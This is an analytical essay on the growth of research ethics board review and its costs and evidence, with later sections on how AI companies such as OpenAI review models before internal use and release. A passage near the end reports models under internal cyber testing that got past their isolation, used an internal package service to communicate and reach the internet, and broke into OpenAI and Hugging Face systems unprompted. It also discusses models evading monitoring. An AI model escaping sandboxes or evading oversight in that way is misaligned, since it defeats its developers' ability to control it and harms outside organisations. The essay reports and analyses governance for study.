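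Rewarding paperwork mainly intensifies review, because each signature or form helps show an auditor that the board was diligent. It can also extend review to exempt studies. An exempt study that never reaches the board leaves no record, so an anxious administrator may want the board to look at it just to create one.

The audit figures are weaker evidence about the quality of review. They are shares of the faults auditors recorded, and auditors can spot missing minutes much more easily than a shallow discussion. The 12% might mean that most boards reviewed research well, or that auditors couldn't tell whether they did. Some of the paperwork also matters. The quorum rule keeps a few scientists from approving a colleague's project without an outsider in the room, and without minutes nobody can later check whether the board discussed a danger. An AI company would be rewarding paperwork if its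 auditors checked that a safety report existed and had the right signatures, but never tested whether the evaluation behind it could detect a dangerous model.

More rules and records require people to manage them. *Accommodating Ethical Review* (Haggerty, 2005) responds to two sociologists who wanted better training for board members and a way to appeal decisions. Haggerty accepted that members often arrived knowing little about the guidelines and that boards contradicted one another, sometimes absurdly, but he warned that both reforms would add another layer of bureaucracy. He also warned that formal training would further entrench university officials whose careers depend on it. Members serve temporarily and have other jobs, while the officials stay. On this account, complaints about bad review lead to reforms that create more permanent posts, and the people who hold them have reasons to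 keep the system growing.

Haggerty, a critic who had spent four years on a Canadian board, was making a prediction. He gave no figures on how many officials universities employed or how they affected the scope of review. Permanent staff could also restrain a board, since someone who knows the rules well can tell members that a study is exempt.

Accreditation, in which an outside organization inspects and certifies a university's protections for research subjects, can add to a review board's work or reduce it. A university that wants the certificate has a reason to do whatever it thinks the inspectors like. But Marjorie Speers, who ran an accrediting association, told IRB Advisor that its inspectors also point out when an overburdened board is doing more than federal rules require, for instance by neglecting exemptions and expedited review. Speers also believed that all research on human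 subjects should be under the IRB's authority, so her association was more likely to reduce the work per study than the range of studies. An AI company would encourage the growth Haggerty feared if it built a large review department and promoted the department's managers according to how many reviews they ran.

### Judgment that shifts as bad cases grow rare

Under all these explanations, a reviewer could know that a study is harmless and delay it anyway. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found evidence that a reviewer may instead sincerely come to see more studies as unethical when truly unethical ones become rare.

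In one experiment, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a constant mixture did not change. In another experiment, when threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening.

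For the experiment on ethics review, the researchers wrote 381 short proposals for studies on people, averaging about 25 words. They recruited 361 Americans online to rate whether scientists should be allowed to run the studies, and used the ratings to pick 113 ethical proposals, 80 ambiguous ones and 80 unethical ones. One ethical proposal was to ask people to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give people a plant and call it a remedy for itching, when it would make them itch. An unethical one was to ask people to lick frozen human feces.

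In one study, 84 Harvard students played IRB members, each approving or rejecting 240 proposals. In one group, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. In the other, it was a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. Between their first 48 decisions and their last 48, students in the second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while those in the first group did not. The estimated difference between the groups was about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

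The experiment is clever, but it is very different from a real IRB. The students read a sentence or two and decided alone within seconds, while IRB members read long applications and argue about them. The researchers also tried warning people about the change, telling them to be consistent, and paying them for consistency. None of this removed the effect, but they tried it only with the dots. Gilbert said in Medical Xpress (2018) that awareness of the problem was not enough to prevent it and that no one yet knew what would.

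Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes one explanation, which Levari offered in 2022. People judge an item partly by where it falls between the most extreme examples they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among recent ones. When blue dots become rare, a purplish-blue dot is one of the bluest around, so it looks blue. Levari found that the effect shrank or vanished if the remaining examples of the rare category also became more extreme, which kept the ambiguous items in the same relative position. This suggests that review boards could include a few appalling proposals in members' training, so that members remember what a serious case looks like. Nobody appears to have tested this on a working board.

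Feedback matters even more. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task online and analyzed answers from 51 people. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare, as before. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue instead. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more reluctant to say "yes." This reluctance can also be dangerous. In simulated baggage screening, people missed far more guns and knives when weapons were rare.

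Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern in a different task, searching for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 people without feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms.

The ethics task has less support. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, gave the same research proposals to 60 younger and 60 older adults. The younger group, with an average age of about 22, showed the effect, but the older group, with an average age of about 70, showed no statistically significant effect. The older adults also took about two and a half seconds longer over each proposal, and the researchers wondered whether slower or more careful decisions protect against the shift. The researchers cautioned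 that real judgments are often hours, days or months apart. Levari co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent replication. FORRT's public list of studies that researchers want to see repeated still includes a call for collaborators on a new attempt, under the entry *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

Still, the feedback an IRB gets would encourage its concept of "unethical" to expand. If it rejects a harmless study, the study never runs, and the board never learns of its mistake. It is more likely to hear about an approved study that hurt someone. So the experiments plausibly explain why members' standards might tighten over the years, but they can't explain why federal officials changed the written rules.

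An AI company would create similar conditions if its reviewers saw a long run of safe models and never found out whether the models they held back were dangerous. The opposite drift is at least as plausible. Each time the company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the reviewers may see their worries as a false alarm, which could make them slower to recognize the rare dangerous model. Levari and colleagues also found that when blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed. If alarming test results become common as models grow more capable, reviewers may similarly stop finding them alarming.

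### Pressure from outside the board

Wendy Baldwin, then the executive vice president for research at the University of Kentucky, said in Roehr's article that the pressure on review boards to widen their scope came from outside. Roehr took this to include pressure from other university staff, regulators, the media and the public. Critics often blame mission creep on overzealous boards, but Baldwin disagreed: "It's not like the IRB is saying, 'we want to do everything.'" Guta, Nixon and Wilson (2013) reached a related conclusion from research in Canada in *Resisting the seduction of “ethics creep”*. They found that review boards were themselves regulated, and that ethics review was growing in some ways while facing new constraints in others.

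Baldwin was defending institutions like her own, but the history largely supports her view. Federal officials wrote the vague definitions, circulated the broad assurances and ordered the shutdowns. Auditors decided what to criticize, and university leaders decided what to sign. Boards do have some freedom, as Speers's complaint about unused exemptions shows, and a board that demands written consent from people who cannot read is responsible for that decision. But if a university replaced every member of its board with a critic of IRBs, the new members would face the same auditors and threat of a shutdown, and would soon have reasons to require more paperwork.

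## What wider ethics review cost and what it protected

Critics of research ethics boards usually complain both that boards burden researchers whose work is safe and that they fail to protect people in dangerous studies. These complaints need separate evidence, because a board could waste months of an anthropologist's time and still review every drug trial carefully. The argument against mission creep also depends on a third claim, that boards miss dangerous studies because they spend so much time on safe ones.

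### What ethnographers reported

Wynn's survey of ethnographers was one of the few attempts to measure researchers' experiences of review. Of the 315 respondents, 261 had submitted research to an ethics committee. On their latest project, 76% had not been asked for significant changes, but 20% had been told to make major ones.

Wynn asked this smaller group how the changes had affected research quality and participants' welfare. On quality, 52% thought the changes were harmful, 36% thought they made no difference, and 12% thought they helped. On welfare, 8% thought the changes gave participants better protection, 60% saw no effect, and 32% thought they left participants worse off.

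Wynn concluded from this that "nearly nine out of ten researchers" did not think review improved their work. That overstates the result, because only people whose committees had demanded major changes answered the question. A fifth of 261 is about 52 people, so the 8% who saw better protection may be only four of them. The respondents were also judging demands made on their own projects, and they could not know what would have happened without the changes.

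Still, the 32% is a worrying figure for a system that exists to protect people. Some respondents gave plausible reasons for it. They said that in some countries, people who sign a foreign researcher's document might get into trouble with the government. Another respondent complained that a committee wanted written permission from supervisors and chief executives before any research among their employees. That rule protects the managers, who may be the people the employees want to complain about.

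When Wynn asked all the respondents about review in general, their answers were more favorable. A majority (56%) agreed that it protects participants' rights and welfare. Half disagreed that it was an unwarranted intrusion on their autonomy, and 48% thought committees treated researchers fairly. They were more divided on other points.

| Statement about ethics review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
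| It improves the quality of ethnographic research | 25% | 44% |
| It is reasonably efficient | 37% | 39% |
| It intrudes into areas outside its mandate | 35% | 33% |
| The local committee is qualified to review ethnography | 38% | 33% |
| It impedes ethnographic research | 36% | 32% |

The 8% and the 56% can both be right, because a researcher may believe that committees stop bad projects elsewhere, or make everyone plan more carefully, and still find that the changes to their own project protected nobody. But both figures measure researchers' opinions rather than protection itself, and Wynn did not survey the people those researchers studied.

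The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and its respondents were self-selected. It is also about fifteen years old. It supports a modest version of the first complaint. Most projects got through review without major changes, and when committees intervened heavily in ethnography, the researchers rarely thought it had helped anyone.

### Hours, pounds and abandoned projects

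Ethics review takes time even when a committee approves a project unchanged. In *Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers*, van Teijlingen, Douglas and Torrance (2008) described their attempt to survey and interview British doctors and nurses about how they encouraged patients to exercise. No patients took part. In 2004 the researchers sent a 68-page form to a committee that reviewed studies spanning several regions. The committee approved the project within six weeks and asked for no changes.

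They then needed clearance from four local committees, which were supposed to consider only local matters. One replied within three weeks. Another took five weeks and wanted guarantees about medical indemnity. In the third region, which was reorganizing, an acting director eventually let the study go ahead. The fourth committee sent nothing for two months, then raised concerns about confidentiality that the first committee had not mentioned. The whole process took five months.

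This is a single case, reported by the applicants themselves, but it is more useful than most such accounts because several committees handled the same application. Either the quick committees were careless or the slow one made unnecessary requests. For a questionnaire about doctors' exercise advice, the second explanation is much more likely.

Van Teijlingen and colleagues also cited a research group that timed its own application. The work took 44.5 hours over two weeks, at an estimated cost of £850. A funded project can manage that, but it is a lot for a student who wants to do ten interviews. The estimate doesn't account for the wait for approval, and it seems to leave out the committee members' time as well. Van Teijlingen and colleagues noted that hardly anyone mentions the hours volunteers spend on these committees. Those hours matter most to the argument about mission creep, because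 members could have spent them reviewing riskier studies.

Some of the burden comes from duplication rather than from reviewing safe work. Researchers running one British clinical trial had to send between one and 21 copies of their application to each of 125 committees, which would be wasteful however dangerous the drug was. Researchers also disagree about how much damage delay does. Van Teijlingen and colleagues cited a survey in which only a small proportion of researchers commented that slow approval was making them miss research opportunities.

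*Fitting a square peg in a round hole?* (De Poli, Oyebode and colleagues, 2025) reports similar disagreement among 35 academics in England who had done collaborative research with groups that committees regard as vulnerable, such as people with dementia. The researchers recruited this panel through their own networks and from an earlier focus group. The questionnaire had 66 statements about the academics' experience of review and possible improvements. After two rounds, the panel had reached consensus on 32 of the improvements but on only one statement about their experience. These academics shared an interest in reform but still disagreed about how review treated them, so a single horror story is a poor guide to what happens to other researchers.

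Ethics review may also stop projects before anyone submits them. The 2023 study by two members of the same team, *Research ethics and collaborative research in health and social care*, noted concerns that researchers avoid sensitive topics, vulnerable groups and unfamiliar methods because they expect trouble with review. Nobody has counted the projects avoided this way. Some may have been bad ideas, in which case deterring them was useful.

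### The Keystone checklist

Delay can do much more harm when the research is meant to save lives. In the Keystone project, intensive-care units across Michigan worked with Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, to prevent potentially fatal infections from catheters in large veins. Staff followed a checklist of five familiar precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with an antiseptic. In 2006 Pronovost's team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to this large fall.

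The Johns Hopkins review board had decided that the project was exempt. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections disagreed, concluding in 2007 that the team was doing research on people because it was systematically collecting data to find out whether the program worked. The project therefore needed a board's review and, unless the board waived the requirement, consent from its subjects. The team stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande publicized the case in *The New York Times* that December, and in February 2008 the office announced that the work could continue. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review without individual consent.

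Keystone is probably the best example of oversight obstructing work that prevents deaths, but people often blame the wrong body. The local board had let the project through, and the federal office intervened because it applied the definition of research literally. Under that definition, a hospital could introduce the same checklist without ethics review if it only wanted to improve care, but needed review if it also wanted to learn something other hospitals could use. This rule discourages hospitals from measuring whether their safety programs work, and it doesn't protect patients when the program consists of precautions like handwashing.

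It is hard to say how many people the interruption harmed, because hospitals remained free to use the checklist and nobody seems to have counted any infections the interruption caused. The case shows that regulators can misjudge where the danger is, but not how often they do.

### Overloaded boards

The evidence that boards neglected dangerous research comes largely from federal investigators. GAO, the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office, interviewed board members, officials and researchers for *Scientific Research* (1996). It reported that some boards had so many studies that they could spend only one or two minutes on each. FDA inspectors had found a board that reviewed as many as 200 proposals and ongoing studies at one meeting.

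A board that discusses a study for only one or two minutes may still have given it more attention than that, because boards often assign a few members to read a study closely beforehand. But the other members then have little basis for questioning what those few tell them. Members and researchers also told GAO that boards spent much of their meetings on the wording of consent forms, at the expense of the research design. This intensified review in the wrong place, because a better design might remove a danger that even a well-written form can only warn volunteers about.

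Two years later, the inspector general drew on a wider inquiry to warn that boards' effectiveness was "in jeopardy." Investigators gathered information from about 75 boards and visited six academic health centers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) reported that new studies at those centers had increased by an average of 42% over five years. The centers' most recent board meetings had lasted about two and a half hours and covered, on average, 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to existing studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects, which left less than two minutes per item.

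Boards had the least time for studies they had already approved. One member told the investigators that he looked through the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether any patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had. The inspector general had earlier examined trials of four experimental medical devices and found problems with board oversight in every one. The problems included researchers who implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and a study that continued for six weeks after the board suspended it. A board that relies on researchers' own paperwork may not learn of such violations until someone is hurt.

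These findings are good evidence of strain, but not of widespread injury. The inspector general did not audit individual boards and explicitly did not claim that abuse was common. Two associations, one of them representing medical colleges, called some of the wording alarmist. The 1998 report also repeated the figure of one to two minutes from GAO, so the two reports are only one piece of evidence for that figure.

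The inspector general attributed the strain to six changes: cost-cutting in hospitals, commercial sponsors who wanted quick answers, trials spread over many sites, new fields such as gene therapy, a growing number of proposals, and patients who demanded access to experimental treatment. The list did not include the review of interviews and oral history, so it doesn't fit the usual story about mission creep. The investigators might have heard more about social research if they had visited universities without medical schools. But at the places where volunteers faced the greatest danger, the growth of medical research could overload a board by itself.

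### The University of Minnesota

In 2004 Dan Markingson, a young man with a psychiatric illness, died by suicide while taking part in a University of Minnesota trial that compared antipsychotic drugs already on the market. He had joined the trial one day after a court ordered him into treatment, and the psychiatrist in charge of the trial had given the court a statement supporting the order. These circumstances raised the question of whether Markingson had felt free to refuse to take part.

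After years of criticism, the university's faculty senate asked for an outside review of its current protections for research subjects. For *An External Review of the Protection of Human Research Participants* (2015), Donahue, Frumin and colleagues interviewed 53 people during a two-day visit and examined a sample of 20 studies whose subjects might have had difficulty making decisions. They looked at the board's work from 2011 to 2014, so their findings show how it was performing a decade after a death that had brought it constant scrutiny, but don't explain what went wrong in 2004.

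The team found that review was weak and that reviewers often lacked the right expertise. The university's medical board oversaw 85 psychiatry studies but had only one psychiatrist. Between January and July 2014, he attended four of the 26 meetings that considered new studies, and at those he had to withdraw from four decisions because of possible conflicts of interest. The department for adult blood diseases, cancer and transplants had 145 studies and no specialist on the board. The board could invite outside experts but rarely did. Some interviewees said that the university had recently stopped paying most of the medical board's members, which may have reduced attendance.

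A heavy caseload may have contributed to Minnesota's poor review of psychiatric trials, since the medical board held five meetings a month. Interviews and surveys are unlikely to have contributed much, because the university had two other boards for social and behavioral research, one for faculty projects and one for students'. Donahue and colleagues did not examine those boards, and nobody they interviewed suggested they had problems. Separating social research from medical research is an obvious remedy for mission creep, and the university's review of psychiatric trials was poor even though it had already done this for most of its social research.

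University leaders had also been trying to reduce the burden on researchers. Under an initiative called "Risk Recalibration," they dropped a requirement that faculty take continuing education in responsible research, which reportedly saved 3,900 hours a year. Donahue and colleagues struggled to understand why a university with this history would treat such training as an administrative burden. They couldn't tell whether the initiative had affected the protection of subjects. Still, a campaign against unnecessary work can easily remove necessary work too, especially if the university tracks only the hours saved and not the effect on protection.

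The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor later looked for other victims. It found nobody else who had died while taking part in one of the psychiatry department's industry-sponsored studies, but it thought some researchers had reported harmful events inadequately. The University of Minnesota said it would carry out nearly all of the external review's 63 recommendations by the end of 2016. According to the Minnesota Daily, the overhaul cost more than $7 million and nearly doubled the protection office's budget, and the review board gained panels, staff and meetings. If the university needed that much more money to review its studies properly, sending fewer questionnaires to the board would not have been enough.

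### Why nobody knows how well boards work

A quarter of a century after the inspector general's warning, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two federal agencies overseeing the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States had never assessed how effectively boards protect people. One of them, the FDA, carried out an average of 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. The other, the Office for Human Research Protections, averaged seven, which is fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees.

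Those inspections show whether boards follow the rules, but a board can follow every rule and still approve a dangerous trial. The Office for Human Research Protections found fault with the board's conduct in 52% of its routine inspections, while the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of all its inspections. The agencies visit different boards and use different thresholds, so neither percentage is a failure rate for the system.

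The protection a board provides is hard to measure directly because the board is only one of several safeguards. If nobody is hurt in a drug trial, the board, the researchers or the drug company may have prevented harm, or the drug may simply be safe. Officials rewriting the Common Rule considered a central database of harmful events that might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that data from such different studies would be comparable.

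Even when an injury is well documented, it may be unclear whether the board failed. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT randomly assigned premature babies at 22 American hospitals and research centers to higher or lower oxygen levels. Both ranges were within professional guidelines. Fewer of the babies given less oxygen developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the board at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. The office then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, which it had still not finished ten years later.

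Researchers have suggested sending boards mock proposals to see whether they notice the ethical problems. GAO had tried something similar in 2009, when its investigators invented a medical device and contacted three independent boards, which have no ties to the organizations that do the research. One board approved the fictitious study. Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards fail, but the method is promising. If investigators included some harmless studies, they could also measure how much time boards waste on those, testing both complaints in one experiment.

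*Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (Eder, 2023) cites a 2011 review of 43 studies of American university boards. The review found no evidence about the quality of the boards' decisions or their effectiveness in protecting people, and Eder found that such data were still missing twelve years later. Without them, defenders can't show that boards protect people well, nor can critics show that a smaller system would protect them equally well.

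### What rejection rates miss

Defenders can reasonably reply that much of a board's effect comes before it meets. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the plan may drop the worst parts of it. One of Wynn's respondents welcomed ethics review because colleagues had been advising doctoral students to do covert research. If a student abandons a covert study and proposes an open one, the board's records show only an approval without changes, so a low rejection rate does not prove that review is useless.

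In 1996, GAO concluded that oversight appeared to have made abuses on the scale of Tuskegee less likely by raising awareness and deterring misconduct, though it admitted that little data measured the effect directly. The judgment is sensible, and GAO had interviewed many of those involved. But professional norms and public attitudes had also changed since Tuskegee, so boards don't deserve all the credit. Oversight also deters good research. When a historian gives up on a harmless project, the loss is as invisible as the abuses that oversight prevents.

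The advocacy group Public Citizen objected to letting administrators handle some minimal-risk studies, arguing that riskier research often gets that label by mistake. If that is right, boards need to spend some time on apparently safe work to find the misclassified studies. How much time that justifies depends on how often such mistakes happen, and the group's objection did not include a figure.

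Critics rely heavily on anecdotes. Many of Wynn's respondents who had never had a really bad experience with a committee told a story about a colleague who had, so one foolish decision can look like a pattern to a whole discipline. Critics have some excuse, since most committees deliberate in private and publish few records that outsiders could count. Many researchers comply without much conviction either way. When Wynn asked respondents why they did or didn't submit their work for review, 60% said somebody required it and 17% said it was useful or the right thing to do. Only five people specifically mentioned protecting the people they studied.

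### Whether safe studies crowd out dangerous ones

No study appears to have shown that a board's low-risk caseload caused it to miss a danger in a high-risk study. Critics infer the connection from members' limited time. The inference is reasonable, but it holds only if a board with fewer questionnaires to review would spend the saved hours on drug trials. Members might work fewer hours instead, or the university might cut the board's staff.

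The closest thing to direct evidence is an observation of a single board, which Eder summarized. The board seemed to give social and behavioral research extra scrutiny, even when the risk was minimal, and more members joined the discussion of those studies than of biomedical ones. The observers suggested that members felt more expert about social research. It is easier to have an opinion about a questionnaire than about the dose of an experimental drug. If other boards do the same, easy cases get too much attention for reasons that have little to do with risk. The observation doesn't show that the board's biomedical reviews were any worse as a result.

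The revised Common Rule exempted more kinds of research from review, which gave researchers a chance to test whether safe studies had been crowding out dangerous ones. If they had, boards that used to handle many safe studies should have become better at reviewing drug trials. To check this, researchers would need to know how many studies each board reviewed before and after the change. GAO found that the federal registry's counts were unreliable. Ninety-six organizations, which ran 301 boards in all, had entered the same count for each of their boards. One board's office had removed exempt studies from its count, and another had not. An organization studying the new rule's effects for the National Institutes of Health told GAO that such errors made it hard to tell how much reviewing any institution was doing. Even with accurate counts, researchers would have no agreed way to tell whether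 the reviews had improved.

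## How AI companies review models before internal use and release

AI companies mostly write the rules for their own safety reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies began publishing such rules voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in 2025. OpenAI's policy explains step by step who reviews a model and who decides. Two of the company's models strained that process in the summer of 2026.

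### One model's path through review at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires a review of any deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. This rule covers every frontier model meant for customers, as well as agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if those agents are a substantial advance on earlier systems. An old model needs a new review if OpenAI wants to offer it in a significantly different way, for instance by letting customers retrain it. In doubtful cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply.

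The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. They try to measure the most an attacker could do with the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. For biological weapons, they test whether the model can help at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, and whether it can order materials online. OpenAI still treats the score as a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. Staff send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report.

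The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. For a model that could help a beginner make a known pathogen, the report's case might be that the model refuses such requests even when users try to trick it, and that monitors catch anyone who gets through.

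The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This discourages the intensification that researchers complain about in ethics review, but it also gives a product team grounds to object to anything that takes time. Many reviews may be fairly quick, because OpenAI expects most deployments to rely largely on safeguards it has already tested.

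### Who makes the decision

The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and can act without waiting for the advisory group. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster," meaning it can't block a release by withholding its view. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

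In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index*, a report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group. This makes sense because the people who can overrule the safety reviewers are also responsible for the company's revenue. But a group with a veto might acquire the incentives of an IRB, which is blamed for disasters and hears little about the benefits lost to its caution. A chief executive who must weigh both the risks and the benefits may decide better, provided other people find out when leadership goes against the group's advice. OpenAI's framework is weak on such disclosure. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations, but nothing in the framework requires the company to announce that leadership rejected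 one.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't mention a separate power to delay a release, but the board can delay one by reversing the decision to release, since the model then has to wait until the company meets the board's terms. The framework doesn't require the committee's approval for a release, so to stop a bad release in advance, the committee has to hear about it in time and choose to step in.

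### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the Index, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The grades also reflect company structure and whistleblower protection, so they are at best a rough guide to how well a company reviews its models. The Future of Life Institute's written findings are more useful.

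Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is comparatively detailed, and the company has committed to outside audits. But in version 3.0 Anthropic retreated from an earlier commitment to pause, and the Institute wanted measurable thresholds in place of qualitative ones. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover internal deployment and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Institute could not tell which body inside the company, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended a dedicated risk officer. Meta has published more about how it identifies risks but needs a way to audit whether it follows its framework. The Institute also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could deter employees from reporting problems with a review.

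Microsoft is on METR's list of companies with a published policy, but the Index doesn't cover it, so it has no grade.

Some companies have less in place. The Institute found no procedure at xAI linking deployment decisions to when a model crosses a threshold. Without that link, even if reviewers proved a model was dangerous, xAI's rules would not require the company to act. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no framework.

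The Institute reported that even leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. A review body can therefore do its job well and still have no assurance that the company will pause.

### How a model can do harm before release

Companies test and use models internally long before releasing them to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with some safeguards reduced to see the full extent of the danger. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

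*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article, summarizes OpenAI's later report on how this happened. The agents were supposed to be cut off from one another, but they could all write files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet. The service became unstable and went down on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The model mainly responsible was a research model that the company did not plan to release.

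OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said in a statement that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. This was a sensible way to use limited resources, but it required OpenAI to know in advance which work was dangerous.

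The incident also exposed a gap in a system built around deployment. A research model under test has no release date and may never have one, so the usual trigger for review may not apply. The framework does allow OpenAI to select a model for review during development, but only if the company's forecasts suggest it might pose a severe risk, so the company has no reason to select a model it underestimates. The dangerous activity was also itself a safety test, of the general kind that advisory groups use as evidence. A company that waits for the results before adding protections may add them too late.

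Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached real organizations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A model can access far more systems and data once it moves from isolated testing to everyday use by staff. At OpenAI, it may have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. A model that makes mistakes there, or works against its instructions, could leak secrets or damage the systems that monitor it. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong enough hacking abilities could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine its ability to track every other risk.

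### Rules for internal use

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on the governance of internal deployment. The report focused mainly on two dangers. A misaligned model could gain influence over the development of its successors if a company used it for AI research, and a small group of people could gain great power from a model that nobody outside knew about. The report proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, test whether models hide their aims, limit which people and systems inside the company can use a powerful model, set up dedicated oversight, and share key information with governments. The July 2026 incident supports the general warning, although it began in a test environment rather than in the everyday internal use that the report mostly discusses.

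In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. It published three answers. One company answered "before" and another "after." The third had finished the outside tests for cyberattacks, scheming and models' awareness of their own situation beforehand, but not necessarily the others. The "after" was apparently OpenAI's, since the 2026 Index told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after." The question covered only outside tests, so a company that answered "after" may still have run its own tests first.

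The Institute also asked companies what level of safety testing they required before broad internal use. One company had no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI replied that models at the Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. Its reply left out that its framework also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use if the model reaches the High level for cyberattacks. All these answers are self-reported.

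California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal use. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't set a test that a model must pass before staff can use it, and no state official has to approve that use.

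OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with California and European Union rules, covers internal use narrowly. It applies to released models and, "in some cases internally," to the risk of a model circumventing oversight. California's law mentions that risk as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model that helped an employee steal a dangerous biological design would also pose such a risk, even if it never evaded oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may cover this case, but OpenAI can change that policy on its own.

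In November 2026, OpenAI said it reviews the safety of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that before a model leaves isolation for everyday work, staff test whether it tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. They also replay records of earlier coding work to see how the model would have behaved. Once the model is in use, OpenAI monitors everything it generates for staff. The advisory group may check the decision at any stage but is not required to. OpenAI lists tests by outside organizations among the steps for public release, so staff may use a model widely before outsiders have examined it.

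### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

On August 7, 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

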